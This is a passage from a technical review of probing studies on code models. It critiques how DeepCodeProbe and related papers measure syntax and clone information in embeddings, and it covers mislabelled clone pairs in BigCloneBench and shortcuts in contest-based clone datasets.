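Majdinasab and colleagues say the second experiment shows that the embeddings capture much more syntactic information than the first experiment suggested. But both experiments used the same embeddings and differed only in the target, which was far easier to guess in the second. A random guess at a yes-or-no flag is right half the time, whereas a random guess from a vocabulary of 1,000 equally common labels would be right 0.1% of the time.

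For ASTNN, a probe that always gave the same answer might come close to 99%. In the first experiment, ASTNN's lists had one entry for each statement tree. If the flags follow the same arrangement, each flag records whether the root of a statement tree has a child, and nearly every root does. All six statement trees in `total` would get a "yes". If the flags instead cover every node of the syntax tree, 99% is more impressive, since only four of the eight nodes in the two-line example have children. But a probe could still do well just by recognising node labels, which ASTNN receives as input, because an assignment always has children and a variable name never does.

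The increase for labels, from 8.65% to 62.11% accuracy for C, is harder to explain by guessing alone. In the first experiment $u$ held each label's index in the vocabulary, and in the second it held the label itself. These identify the same thing, except that rare labels share one index. The format of the target could account for the increase. If the first probe had to predict the index as a number, it would have had to learn an arbitrary numbering. For example, if the correct index was 412, an answer of 411 would be wrong and no closer in meaning than an answer of 7. A probe that chooses among labels would not have to learn this numbering. Majdinasab and colleagues do not describe the output format in enough detail to confirm this explanation, and the second experiment may also have used a different set of nodes.

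The ranking of the models also suggests that the accuracies depend heavily on how each model's lists were built and scored. CodeSumDRL did far better than ASTNN on all three full lists but came last on both simplified ones. If both experiments measured how much syntax a model encodes, it would be odd for CodeSumDRL to encode more of the detail than ASTNN but less of the outline.

A fair version of the second experiment would report, beside each accuracy, the accuracy of always guessing the most common answer. It would also run the same probe on an untrained ASTNN. If that probe reached 97% on the flags, training ASTNN would have contributed very little.

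### Does funcGNN concentrate on edges?

In the first experiment, accuracy is highest, at 98.51%, for the edges of funcGNN's control flow graphs. Majdinasab and colleagues conclude that funcGNN gives particular importance to edges when it detects clones. They point out that this fits its training objective, which is to predict the edit distance between two graphs.

funcGNN receives those edges as input, however, and the layer that they probed uses the edges to compute its output. Nair, Roy and Meinke (2020), in *funcGNN*, start with a vector for each node that has a 1 in one position and 0 everywhere else. Each graph layer then replaces a node's vector with

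$$h_v' = \mathrm{relu}\left(W \cdot \mathrm{mean}\left(\{h_v\} \cup \{h_u : u \in N_v\}\right)\right),$$

where $N_v$ is the set of $v$'s neighbours, $W$ is a matrix of learned weights and relu turns negative numbers into zero.

In the graph for `total`, each of the five nodes gets one position in a vector, in the order `s = 0`, loop test, `return s`, `p > 0`, `s = s + p`. The node `return s` starts as (0, 0, 1, 0, 0), and its only neighbour, the loop test, starts as (0, 1, 0, 0, 0). If $W$ leaves vectors unchanged, the new vector for `return s` is their average, (0, ½, ½, 0, 0). Its non-zero entries identify the node and its neighbour, so they reveal the edge before the network has learned anything.

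The real funcGNN is less tidy because it has three such layers, so each vector also mixes in nodes up to three steps away, and because $W$ scrambles the positions. Still, a network with random weights would average over the same edges, so a probe might recover many of them even if funcGNN were untrained. The untrained baseline is therefore essential here.

Even a guess that ignores the embedding could do well, depending on how the probe represents the edges, which the pseudocode doesn't specify. The probe might use a table with a cell for each pair of nodes and a 1 wherever there is an edge. For a graph with 100 nodes and 110 edges, each recorded in both directions, 9,780 of the 10,000 cells would be 0, so always answering "no edge" would be right 97.8% of the time. The probe might instead use a list of edges. funcGNN's graphs come from Soot, a tool that breaks Java statements into simpler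 instructions, and long stretches of them are probably chains in which each instruction leads to the next. Guessing that every node leads to the following one would then get many edges right.

The claim about attention has a separate problem because funcGNN's attention mechanism comes after the probed layer and assigns weights to nodes, not edges. A probe on the earlier layer cannot show which nodes receive the most weight. The mechanism averages all the node vectors, transforms the average into a summary of the graph, and weights each node according to the dot product of its vector with that summary. Nair and colleagues intended this to favour nodes with mathematical operations over those that only assign or initialise variables.

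Adding or deleting an edge changes the edit distance, so the training objective could explain why edges are easy to read. But adding, deleting or replacing a node changes the distance too, so node labels should also be easy to read, and the probe's accuracy on them was only 39.26%. The difference may arise because there are many possible labels, while an edge is either present or absent.

### What the larger networks add

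The accuracies for ASTNN on C rose from about 9% to between 13% and 15% when the layers grew from 128 to 256 units, then fell back to about 9% at 512 units. Majdinasab and colleagues describe this as improvement that slows down, but the gain disappeared. They report one figure for each size and no repeated training runs, so the rise at 256 units could be due to chance.

CodeSumDRL is the exception to DeepCodeProbe's conclusion that model size hardly matters. Doubling its encoder to 1,024 units raised probe accuracy on all three lists by about nine points, a relative increase of nearly a third for labels. At 4,096 units, its probes still did better than at the original size.

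The nine-point gain does not show that the larger encoder learned more syntax, because enlarging the probed layer also lengthens the embedding, which gives the probe more inputs and more weights. The probe's hidden layer may have grown too. Probing an equally large encoder with random weights would show how much of the gain comes from the longer embedding.

They attribute the later declines to overfitting, in which a network fits its training examples so closely that it does worse on new ones. For funcGNN, they point out that the larger version was worse at detecting clones. For CodeSumDRL, they cite the fall in the probe's accuracy, but this doesn't test for overfitting, because a network can get better at describing new programs while its embeddings become less useful for rebuilding syntax trees. A larger network also needs more computation for each training step, so if they really held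 computation constant, it trained for fewer steps and may instead have learned too little.

### The replies to these doubts

Majdinasab and colleagues acknowledge that a probe could give a distorted view of what a model has learned. They respond that they validated the embeddings by comparing clones with non-clones, and ran experiments on both trained and randomly initialised networks. But for the random networks they report only cosine similarities, which don't show how accurately a probe could predict the lists from an untrained network's embeddings.

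In reply, DeepCodeProbe also points to its tests of several data representations and several layers. Trying a second representation was useful because it showed how much the accuracies depend on that choice, but it does not show which representation gives the correct result. To answer doubts about its conclusions, DeepCodeProbe offers the experiment with larger networks, which lacks baselines that the other two experiments also lack.

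DeepCodeProbe's choice of models is easier to defend. It used only models with public code and data, in order to reproduce the original results and rule out a badly trained detector as the cause of a negative finding. A negative finding could still come from a faulty probe.

DeepCodeProbe cautions that models with other architectures might give different results. Its comparison of small models with large language models also needs caution. It contrasts its accuracies with figures above 80% in earlier probing studies and suggests that small models lack the capacity to represent full syntax. But those studies used different targets and scoring rules. AST-Probe, for instance, reports F1 scores for the nodes of a rebuilt tree. Comparing small and large models would require giving both the same target and scoring them in the same way.

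### Is full syntax unnecessary?

DeepCodeProbe's broadest conclusion is that the four models do not need the full syntax, because they do well on their benchmarks even though the probes cannot recover that syntax from their embeddings. The probe results are the weak step in this argument, since the low accuracies may have come from the probes or the targets rather than the embeddings.

The conclusion could still be true. A detector of semantic clones should give `total` and `credit` similar embeddings even though their trees differ, so discarding some syntax could help it. This follows from the task itself, without any probing. A researcher could test it on a real detector by measuring how well the same probe recovers syntax before and after the detector is trained. If the detector's accuracy on clones rose while the probe's accuracy fell, the detector would be learning to identify clones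 without some of the syntactic detail.

Majdinasab and colleagues also recommend that developers train small models on syntax trees or control flow graphs instead of plain text. They argue that trees and graphs leave out irrelevant details and state the syntax explicitly, so a small model has less to learn beyond the task itself. This is plausible, but every model in the study takes trees or graphs as input, so the study doesn't compare them with text. Testing the claim would require training one version of a small network on trees and another on the text of the same programs.

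### What the study leaves untested about pairs

DeepCodeProbe's numbers support two of its findings in a limited form. A small probe can predict the edges of a control flow graph from funcGNN's graph layer, though training may have contributed nothing to this result. A larger encoder made syntax easier for a probe to predict from CodeSumDRL's embeddings, but the embeddings were also longer, which may explain the gain.

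All of DeepCodeProbe's targets, from the position of a node to the presence of a child, describe a single program rather than a relation between two. Even perfect or zero accuracy on them would not show whether ASTNN and funcGNN encode what makes two programs clones.

In funcGNN, the comparison happens only after the probed layer. Once the attention mechanism has produced one embedding for each graph, $h_i$ and $h_j$, a component called a neural tensor network computes

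$$\sigma\left(h_i^{\top} W^{[1:k]} h_j + V \begin{bmatrix} h_i \\ h_j \end{bmatrix} + b\right).$$

The second term, with the weight matrix $V$, only adds up separate scores for the two graphs, like a linear probe on a concatenation. The first term multiplies entries of one embedding by entries of the other, so it can compare the two graphs. It does this with $k$ sets of weights, and the result is a vector of $k$ numbers that describes the pair. Further layers combine this vector with the results of matching individual nodes to predict the edit distance.

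The data for a relational probe already exist. Nair and colleagues approximated the edit distance for each pair of graphs in their training data, because exact calculation is impractical for graphs with more than 16 nodes. A researcher could train a probe to predict that distance from $\lvert h_i - h_j \rvert$, then repeat the procedure with an untrained funcGNN. Probing the vector of $k$ numbers in the same way would show how much the comparison step adds.

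## What do pretrained code models encode about programs that do the same thing?

Unlike DeepCodeProbe, several studies of pretrained code models have compared the embeddings of programs that do the same thing, such as solutions to the same contest problem or translations of the same function. They show that these embeddings tend to be similar. A detector of semantic clones also has to distinguish a correct program from one that is almost correct, and there is much less evidence that embeddings separate the two.

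### Accepted and rejected solutions

Troshin and Chirkova made an early attempt in 2022 with a task they call "Algorithm". They chose a simple problem from the contest site Codeforces that amounts to checking whether every character in a string has an identical neighbour, so `aabbb` passes and `abab` fails. They collected 550 accepted and 384 rejected Python solutions of at most 1,000 characters, averaged each program's token vectors, and trained a linear probe to tell the two groups apart. Correct and incorrect solutions to such a problem often look alike. For example, a program that only checks that no letter occurs exactly once would look reasonable but wrongly accept `abab`.

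The probe on CodeT5-base had an error of 22.8%, compared with 41.1% for always predicting "accepted". But a linear classifier using only weighted word counts did almost as well. BERT, which was pretrained only on English, did about as well as the code models, although it did worse on six of the other seven tasks. Troshin and Chirkova conclude that code models have a limited understanding of what programs do.

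The experiment is too small to rank the models. Each error rate is measured on about 700 test programs, so it has a standard error of about 1.6 points. The gap between PLBART-base (24.6%) and PLBART-large (22.5%) could easily be due to chance.

In this task, the classifier predicts a label for a single program, and the programs it should reject need not behave alike, since each can be wrong in a different way. The result therefore does not directly show a failure to recognise semantic equivalence, although Troshin and Chirkova describe it that way.

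The same submissions could also be used to train a probe to predict whether two programs are clones. Any two accepted solutions form a clone pair, at least on the contest's tests, for a total of 150,975 pairs. Pairing each accepted solution with each rejected one gives 211,200 non-clone pairs. These would be hard to distinguish from clones because both programs attempt the same problem.

### What fine-tuning for clone detection removes

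Troshin and Chirkova also fine-tuned PLBART for five tasks and repeated their probes on each version. Three of the tasks produce text or code: translating Python into Java, writing Java from a description, and describing Java in English. The other two, clone detection and defect detection, need only a yes-or-no answer. Probe accuracy fell most on the versions fine-tuned for these two tasks and barely fell on the version fine-tuned for translation. Troshin and Chirkova suggest that models trained for yes-or-no tasks may rely on spurious features instead of syntax or semantics.

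A loss of information does not by itself show that a detector relies on shortcuts, because a detector that had learned what programs do could also discard details that a translator needs. The renaming experiments of Xu and colleagues are better evidence.

Fine-tuning sometimes removes little of what a pretrained code model encodes. *Towards Efficient Fine-tuning of Pre-trained Code Models* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2023) probed UniXcoder, a 12-layer code model, before and after fine-tuning it to find code that matches an English query. Probe accuracy stayed at almost 100% for token types and fell only from 95.6% to 95.1% for matching a program with its syntax tree, but it fell from 89.8% to 62.2% for cyclomatic complexity.

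Their probe received a weighted mixture of all the layers, which may explain why so much survived fine-tuning. If fine-tuning changes only the upper layers, the probe can still use the lower ones. Shi and colleagues found such a pattern. At each layer, they calculated the cosine similarity of every pair of 5,000 programs, then correlated the values from before and after fine-tuning. For all five tasks, including clone detection, the correlation was above 0.8 in each of the bottom nine layers. In the top layer it was at most 0.5 for every task except code completion.

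They then fine-tuned UniXcoder for clone detection and got an F1 score of 0.95 with every layer trainable and 0.94 with the bottom 11 layers frozen. The remaining layer and the classifier above it act like a very large probe, with 8.3 million weights. Their high score suggests that pretraining had already supplied most of what this clone dataset requires, but a probe that large could also have learned the task itself from the 901,000 training pairs. Repeating the experiment with random weights in the 11 frozen layers would show how much pretraining contributed.

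### Ranking programs by behaviour

The same study includes a probe that does compare programs. It uses POJ-104, a collection of 104 programming problems with 500 C or C++ solutions each. Shi and colleagues trained a linear map $M$ on frozen embeddings so that solutions to the same problem would end up close together. With Euclidean distance, the distance between two programs is

$$\lVert Mu - Mv \rVert = \lVert M(u - v) \rVert.$$

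This distance is zero for identical embeddings and does not change when the two programs are swapped. The map can also shrink the parts of the embedding that are unrelated to the problem. The distance therefore avoids the main flaw of a linear probe on concatenated embeddings, which is that it cannot test whether the two embeddings match.

The score is mean average precision. For each program, the researchers rank the other programs by distance, calculate the precision at every rank where a solution to the same problem appears, and average these values. If a program has two matches, at ranks 1 and 4, its average precision is (1/1 + 2/4) / 2 = 0.75. The final score is the mean of the average precisions of all programs.

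Pretrained UniXcoder scored 73.25%, and a randomly initialised version scored 46.10%. A random ordering would score only a few percent, so much of the performance did not require pretraining. Solutions to one problem often share constants and output strings, and a random network can preserve this overlap. The 27-point gain from pretraining is good evidence that it makes solutions to the same problem easier to group. After fine-tuning for code search, the pretrained model still scored 71.55%.

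### Renamed and translated programs

Yin and colleagues studied two larger models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which generate text from left to right. They used HumanEval-X, a set of short programming tasks with unit tests and solutions in several languages. In one experiment, they replaced programmer-chosen names with random strings of two to seven characters, left keywords and library names unchanged, and kept only the renamed programs that still passed the tests. In another experiment, they paired solutions to the same task in different languages, such as Python and Java. For each pair, they averaged the token vectors at every layer and compared the two averages by cosine similarity.

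Similarity was high for both kinds of pair in layers 8 to 15 of Llama and layers 31 to 43 of Qwen. Yin and colleagues also trained a linear probe at each layer to predict the type of syntax-tree node a token belongs to. Accuracy was highest in the earliest layers, fell to a minimum near layer 9 of Llama and layer 36 of Qwen, and then recovered. They call the middle layers, where similarity was high, "concept layers" and conclude that these layers represent a program's logic largely independently of its language.

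High similarity between equivalent programs is hard to interpret without the similarity of unrelated programs, which Yin and colleagues do not report. All the embeddings at a layer may have a large component in common. Suppose the embeddings of two programs are

$$u = ac + p, \qquad v = ac + q,$$

where $c$ is a direction that all programs share, and $p$ and $q$ are specific to each program. If all three have length one and $p$ and $q$ are at right angles to $c$, then

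$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{a^2 + p \cdot q}{a^2 + 1}.$$

Let $p \cdot q$ be 0.5 for equivalent programs and 0 for unrelated ones:

| Size of shared component ($a$) | Equivalent programs | Unrelated programs | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 |

The second layer would show higher similarity between equivalent programs, even though it holds the same information about each program and the gap is smaller. A similarity peak in the middle layers could therefore reflect a larger shared component.

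### How good is the clone detection result?

A test of clone detection supplies the missing comparison because it includes non-clones. Yin and colleagues ran one at every layer by applying a threshold to cosine similarity. The F1 score peaked at 0.823 for Llama (layer 9) and about 0.86 for Qwen (layer 38). Asking the models directly whether two programs were equivalent gave lower scores, 0.684 for Llama and 0.768 for Qwen.

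Both peaks fall inside the bands found in the similarity experiments, which used different data. This makes it less likely that these layers did best only because of the particular clone dataset.

How impressive the scores are depends on the share of clones in the data. If a fraction $\pi$ of the pairs are clones, always answering "clone" gives a recall of 1 and a precision of $\pi$, so

$$F_1 = \frac{2\pi}{1 + \pi}.$$

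Yin and colleagues attribute their benchmark to *The Struggles of LLMs in Cross-Lingual Code Clone Detection* (Moumoula, Kaboré and colleagues, 2024). The benchmark contains 3,000 clone pairs and 3,000 non-clone pairs from CodeNet, a large collection of contest solutions. Each pair consists of a Java program and a program in one of ten other languages. Always answering "clone" gives an F1 score of 0.667.

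Assuming the scores are for the clone class and Yin and colleagues kept this balance, always answering "clone" would score 0.667. Llama's 0.684 when asked directly is barely better, so beating it by 20% is a modest achievement. The layer 9 score of 0.823 is still well above 0.667. If precision and recall are equal, it means about 82% of pairs are classified correctly.

The comparison with direct questions is also uneven. Only the embedding method used labelled pairs, to choose its threshold. The models that answered the questions were base versions, which had not been trained to follow instructions.

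Results from Moumoula and colleagues show that direct questions can be unreliable and that the F1 score for clones is misleading. When asked whether two programs were clones, LLaMA2-Chat-7B answered yes for 98% of clones and 96% of non-clones, which gave an F1 score of 0.67 but an accuracy of 51%. When a second prompt avoided the word "clone" and asked whether the programs performed a similar task, accuracy rose to 59% but F1 fell to 0.50. The same change raised GPT-3.5-Turbo's F1 from 0.34 to 0.79.

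These are the F1 scores for clones on the CodeNet pairs. The exact test pairs may differ between the two studies.

| Method | Use of labelled pairs | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Always answer "clone" | None | 0.667 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, asked directly | None | 0.684 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, asked directly | None | 0.768 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, asked about similar tasks | None | 0.79 |
| Cosine similarity, Llama layer 9 | Choosing a threshold | 0.823 |
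| Cosine similarity, Qwen layer 38 | Choosing a threshold | about 0.86 |
| Classifier on $\lvert u - v \rvert$, OpenAI embeddings | Training | 0.99 |

The last row is a support vector machine, a classifier that can learn curved boundaries, which Moumoula and colleagues trained on embeddings from OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large. On the same embeddings, a cosine threshold reached an average F1 of 0.78 across clones and non-clones, compared with 0.99 for the trained classifier. Cosine similarity can thus miss a lot of information that a trained probe can use, and Llama's middle layers may also hold more information about clones than 0.823 reflects.

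### The same problem or the same behaviour?

The non-clones in this benchmark are unusually easy to recognize. Moumoula and colleagues grouped problems by embeddings of their English descriptions and took the most complicated problem from each group. They paired a solution to that problem with a solution to the problem whose description had the most distant embedding. A non-clone pair might therefore combine a program about strings with one about graphs. A model could recognize such pairs as non-clones by topic, without representing exactly what either program computes.

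Moumoula and colleagues acknowledge that their method may exclude "close misses", pairs of similar programs from different problems. It also excludes incorrect solutions to the same problem, because the data includes only accepted code. The benchmark therefore does not test whether an embedding distinguishes `total` from the copy that caps the sum at 100.

The trained classifier may also have scored high by exploiting differences in length or complexity between the problems used for clone and non-clone pairs. Moumoula and colleagues built the non-clone pairs first and took the clone pairs from the remaining problems, so the two sets of problems could differ in these ways. Taking the absolute difference between embeddings removes some information about each program, but not necessarily all of it. A classifier trained only on length, complexity and shared constants would be a useful baseline.

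Embeddings do well when non-clones solve different problems, as in POJ-104 and the CodeNet pairs, but they hardly improve on word counts in the "Algorithm" task, where correct and incorrect programs address the same problem. This is consistent with embeddings encoding which problem a program addresses much more clearly than whether it solves it. However, the "Algorithm" task used fewer than a thousand programs and much smaller models, so it cannot show whether the same is true of newer ones.

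*Evaluating Language Models on Cross-Language Code Functional Equivalence* (2026) introduces PolyHuman, a benchmark of contest programs in C++, Java and Python. The paper tests whether newer language models can tell if two programs are equivalent, and whether their answers rely on surface similarities in wording or structure, but it doesn't test the models' embeddings.

*Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (2026) does probe the hidden states of models, in this case models that edit software over many steps. The probes predicted properties of the current program better than chance. The best AUC for predicting whether the program was well formed was 0.78, compared with 0.5 for guessing, and semantic properties were generally easier to predict. But these are again properties of a single program, not of whether two programs do the same thing.

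### Clone detection with nine neurons

A probe for clones may need very few of the numbers that a model computes. Sharma, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Redundancy and Concept Analysis for Code-trained Language Models*, took seven models with 12 layers each. Counting the initial word vectors as another layer, each example gave them 13 vectors of 768 entries, or 9,984 "neurons". They trained a linear probe on all of these, ranked the neurons by the size of their weights, and trained a new probe on the highest-ranked ones. For clone detection, the F1 scores were:

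| Model | All 9,984 neurons | Selected neurons | Number selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.723 | 0.715 | 169 |
| RoBERTa | 0.815 | 0.820 | 469 |
| CodeBERT | 0.805 | 0.799 | 9 |
| GraphCodeBERT | 0.805 | 0.809 | 9 |
| UniXcoder | 0.828 | 0.821 | 69 |
| CodeGPT, Java | 0.778 | 0.764 | 9 |
| CodeGPT, Python | 0.751 | 0.721 | 9 |

CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT scored almost as well with nine neurons as with all of them. Other selections of neurons also worked. When Sharma and colleagues combined several selection methods, nine neurons from RoBERTa's lower layers scored 0.835, higher than all 9,984 of its neurons together.

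Sharma and colleagues fine-tuned every model for clone detection before probing it, so these results do not show that pretrained models encode the clone relation in nine neurons. Fine-tuning trains the network to encode its prediction in a form that a simple output layer can read, and a few neurons are enough to encode a yes-or-no prediction. A probe on those neurons may only recover that prediction. Running the same neuron selection on models that had not been fine-tuned would show how compactly pretraining encodes the relation.

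Sharma and colleagues leave open whether the task needs so few neurons or the models rely on shortcuts. There is some reason to suspect shortcuts, because RoBERTa was pretrained on English text, yet its probe did slightly better than the one on CodeBERT.

Sharma and colleagues used a control task when probing for the type of each token in Java code, but ran no comparable control for clone detection. On the original data, a probe on CodeBERT was 99% accurate on the real types and 77% accurate on randomly assigned ones. Many tokens, such as `=` and parentheses, always have the same type, so a probe can memorise them. After those tokens were removed, accuracy fell to 86% on the real types and 15% on the random ones.

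### Which layers carry syntax and which carry behaviour?

The studies agree that the final layer is rarely the best place to read a program's behaviour, but the best layer for reading syntax differs between them. *Unveiling Code Pre-Trained Models* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2022) examined seven code models and found that relations between tokens were easier to read in shallow layers and the role of an individual token in deep ones. Its probes did less well on control flow and on dependencies between statements than on syntax.

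*What, Where, and How* (Wilam, 2026) compares two models of similar size, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B. For each construct, such as a `for` loop, Wilam wrote 50 prompts containing it, looked for neurons that were active in all of them, and excluded those that also responded when the keyword appeared in a comment, string or name. The remaining neurons were most concentrated around layers 17 to 19 in Qwen and layers 6 to 7 in DeepSeek. Within each model, the layers were similar for Python and Rust.

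The table puts these findings beside those of Shi and colleagues for UniXcoder and Yin and colleagues for Llama and the larger Qwen model:

| Model | Layers | Syntax | Programs that do the same thing |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniXcoder | 12 | Mostly layers 4–7 | Spread across all layers |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | Clearest in the earliest layers, weakest near 9 | Best at layer 9 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 64 | Clearest in the earliest layers, weakest near 36 | Best at layer 38 |
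| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 28 | Most specific neurons around 17–19 | Not tested |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 32 | Most specific neurons at 6–7 | Not tested |

Even where the studies point to "middle layers" for behaviour, the depth varies. Layer 9 is 28% of the way through Llama and layer 38 is 59% of the way through the larger Qwen model, so the best layer for one model may not suit another.

The figures for UniXcoder also measure something different from the others. Shi and colleagues learned a weight for each layer while training the probe, and took larger weights as a sign that a layer contributed more. If two neighbouring layers contain almost the same information, the probe can use either one. Similar weights across layers may therefore mean that all layers encode equally well which problem a program solves, or only that the layers are redundant.

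Much of the disagreement about syntax may come from differences in what the probes predict. The probe of Yin and colleagues predicts a single token's node type, which often follows from the token itself. For example, the word `for` usually belongs to a loop. Early layers stay close to the original tokens, so such a probe could do well there by recognising words. Troshin and Chirkova usually found syntax clearest in layers 4 to 10, but they tested for properties that depend more on context, such as a token's path from the root of the syntax tree.

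The dip in the middle layers could therefore reflect a loss of word identity as much as a loss of syntax. Hewitt and Liang's control task, with random node types as labels, could help distinguish the two. If accuracy on the random types fell just as sharply near layer 9, the dip would be weak evidence that the model loses syntax there.

Wilam argues that the contrast between Qwen and DeepSeek counts against a general claim that syntax belongs in early layers. The two models do differ in which neurons respond strongly to a construct, but Yin and colleagues measured what a linear probe can decode. Wilam's own linear probes distinguished real constructs from misplaced keywords with 97.6% to 99.7% accuracy at every layer of Qwen, so the task was too easy to reveal any difference between layers.

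Yin and colleagues also used different vectors to test for syntax and to detect clones. Their syntax probe uses one token's vector at a time, while their clone detector uses the average over all the tokens in a program. Averaging may cancel out details that vary from token to token, so a layer could encode a lot of syntax and still produce averages that work well for finding clones. To test whether information about behaviour replaces information about syntax in the middle layers, a researcher could probe the averaged vectors for properties such as tree depth and compare the accuracies with the clone scores at each layer.

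## How can clone datasets mislead a probe?

A probe learns whatever predicts its labels. If the clone pairs in a dataset share variable names, a probe can succeed by recovering those names from the embeddings, and a researcher may wrongly conclude that the model encodes behaviour. If many labels are wrong, a probe can fail on embeddings that encode behaviour well. Detectors usually learn from the same datasets, so a flaw in the data can affect both the detector and its probe.

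### How BigCloneBench got its labels

BigCloneBench contains more than eight million clone pairs of Java methods from about 25,000 open-source projects. *TriFusion-LLM* (2026) still calls it the de facto standard for evaluating clone detection. BigCloneBench's makers designed it to measure how many known clones a detection tool finds, and did not intend it for semantic clones.

*How the Misuse of a Dataset Harmed Semantic Clone Detection* (Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul, 2025) describes how BigCloneBench was built. Its makers chose 43 common tasks, such as copying a file, and wrote one or more exemplar functions for each. They then searched Java projects for methods containing related terms. Judges reviewed these methods one at a time and decided whether each performed the task. A method could qualify even if it also did unrelated things. 88% of the methods had only one judge.

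A program then formed the pairs. Any two accepted methods or exemplars for the same task became a clone pair, and an exemplar and a rejected method became a non-clone pair. For file copying, 6 exemplars and 3,084 accepted methods gave 3,090 × 3,089 / 2 = 4,772,505 clone pairs. Nobody checked the pairs themselves. One accepted method uploads a file to a server, so it counts as a clone of every method that copies a file from one folder to another.

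The makers also assigned clone types automatically by comparing text. About 95% of the clone pairs share less than half of their lines or tokens and fall into a category called "Weakly Type-3/Type-4". Researchers often use this category to train and test semantic clone detectors.

### Checking the labels by hand

Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul drew a random sample of 406 pairs from this category, covering all 43 tasks. Each independently judged whether the two methods in a pair had the same main purpose, and they settled their 42 disagreements by discussion. They judged only 27 pairs to be clones. After weighting each task by its share of the dataset, they estimate that 93.9% of the clone labels in this category are wrong, with a 95% confidence interval of 91.5% to 96.2%. If all 42 disputed pairs count as clones, the estimate is 84.4%.

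These figures depend on a strict definition. Someone looking for every method that copies a file, whatever else it does, would accept more of the pairs, but Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul found no paper that used the category with this looser definition. Some labels are also wrong under any definition. Both reviewers judged that 219 of the 779 sampled methods did not perform the task at all. Of two methods labelled as transposing a matrix, one computes distances between points and the other generates a random graph.

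Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul then reviewed 179 papers that used BigCloneBench and concluded that wrong labels could weaken the claims of 128, though not that those claims are false. One of their examples is ASTNN, which had a reported F1 score of 93.7% on the weakest category. The problem also affects probing, because DeepCodeProbe retrained ASTNN on the model's original data, whose Java part came from BigCloneBench.

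Wrong labels in a clone dataset can make embeddings look worse than they are. Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul used the cosine similarity of embeddings from jina-code-embeddings-1.5B, a model trained for code search, to separate clone pairs from non-clone pairs. The AUC was 0.75 on a balanced sample of BigCloneBench but between 0.99 and 1.00 on six other datasets. A researcher who used only BigCloneBench might conclude that this model encodes the clone relation poorly. The other datasets may simply be easier, so the gap does not prove that wrong labels caused the lower score.

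Wrong labels can also penalise a detector for correct answers. *Detecting Semantic Clones of Unseen Functionality* (Kitsios, Sovrano and colleagues, 2025) trained a version of ASTNN to pull the embeddings of clones together and push those of non-clones apart. On file copying, this version rejected 37 pairs labelled as clones that the ordinary version had accepted. In 33 of these pairs, the two methods did not share a main purpose, so the rejections were correct under the strict definition.

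The GPTCloneBench dataset uses type 1 and type 2 clones as negative examples because it is meant to separate semantic clones from textual ones. A researcher who used them as non-clone pairs would train a probe to reject near-identical programs.

### Labels that one program gives away

In the released version of BigCloneBench, every non-clone pair contains an exemplar function, but only 42,381 of the 8,584,153 clone pairs do. A classifier could therefore label a pair "non-clone" if it contains one of the roughly 100 exemplars and "clone" otherwise. This rule would correctly label every non-clone pair and 99.5% of the clone pairs, for an accuracy of about 99.8% on a balanced sample, without comparing the two functions in any pair. A linear probe on concatenated embeddings could learn this rule even though it cannot test whether the two embeddings match.

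A researcher can detect such leaks with a one-program baseline, which is the same kind of probe trained on the embedding of just one program from each pair. If the labels depend only on the relation between the programs, this probe should score at chance. A detector that reads both programs together mixes them in its vectors, so this test needs a separate encoder.

Pairs can be chosen so that knowing only one program in a pair does not help a probe predict the label. For example, a dataset might contain ten contest problems with ten solutions each, numbered 1 to 10. The clone pairs are all 450 pairs of solutions to the same problem. The non-clone pairs are the 450 pairs of solutions that have the same number but solve different problems. Every program then appears in nine clone pairs and nine non-clone pairs. A probe could still use shortcuts that involve both programs, such as shared names.

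Some researchers have replaced BigCloneBench's non-clone pairs with pairs of methods from different tasks. This weakens the exemplar shortcut but introduces new errors, because the tasks overlap. For example, at least 77 of the methods accepted as copying a directory call a `copyFile` method. Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul found cross-task non-clone pairs in the version of BigCloneBench distributed with CodeXGLUE, a widely used collection of code benchmarks.

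### Contest problems as labels

Contest datasets mostly avoid side tasks, because contestants write each program to solve one problem. POJ-104 comes from a website where students submit solutions to programming exercises. For *Convolutional Neural Networks over Tree Structures for Programming Language Processing*, Mou, Li and colleagues (2014) randomly chose 500 programs for each of 104 problems and trained networks to predict which problem a program solves. Other researchers turned the collection into a clone dataset, also called OJClone, by treating two programs for the same problem as a clone pair.

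*CodeNet* (Puri, Kung and colleagues, 2021) contains almost 14 million submissions to 4,053 problems from two contest sites. It records whether each submission passed the site's tests, and about 54% did. POJ-104 lacks this information, so some of its clone pairs may include faulty programs. Puri and colleagues also found that some POJ-104 problems are identical, such as numbers 26 and 62. Those two problems alone produce 500 × 500 = 250,000 pairs of programs that solve the same problem but are labelled non-clones, though this is only about one in 5,400 of all possible non-clone pairs.

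A bigger concern is that a program's surface features can easily identify which problem it solves. Mou and colleagues trained a classifier using only counts of how often each kind of symbol occurred in a program. It picked the right problem out of 104 for 83.9% of the test programs, while guessing would be right about 1% of the time.

Puri and colleagues ran a similar test on pairs of programs. They counted selected operators and keywords in each program, ignoring all names, comments and constants, and gave both sets of counts to a small neural network. On balanced test sets, the network was 82% to 87% accurate at telling whether two programs solved the same problem. A clone probe with 85% accuracy on such data may therefore have found only how often certain operators and keywords appear.

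### Recognising the task instead of comparing programs

The test programs in that experiment were new, but they solved the same problems as the training programs. A classifier can learn what solutions to each problem typically look like, match each program in a pair to its problem, and label the pair a clone if the problems are the same. This does not require a general ability to compare what programs do, and it fails on problems that were not in the training data. A classifier can learn this shortcut even when no program appears in both the training and test sets.

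Sonnekalb, Gruner and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizability of Code Clone Detection on CodeBERT*, tested new methods and new tasks separately. They fine-tuned CodeBERT on the CodeXGLUE version of BigCloneBench, then tested it on pairs from the full dataset. These are the results in percent:

| Test pairs | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual test set | 93.0 | 95.8 | 94.4 |
| New methods, some familiar tasks | 98.2 | 52.4 | 68.3 |
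| New tasks | 97.8 | 32.7 | 49.0 |

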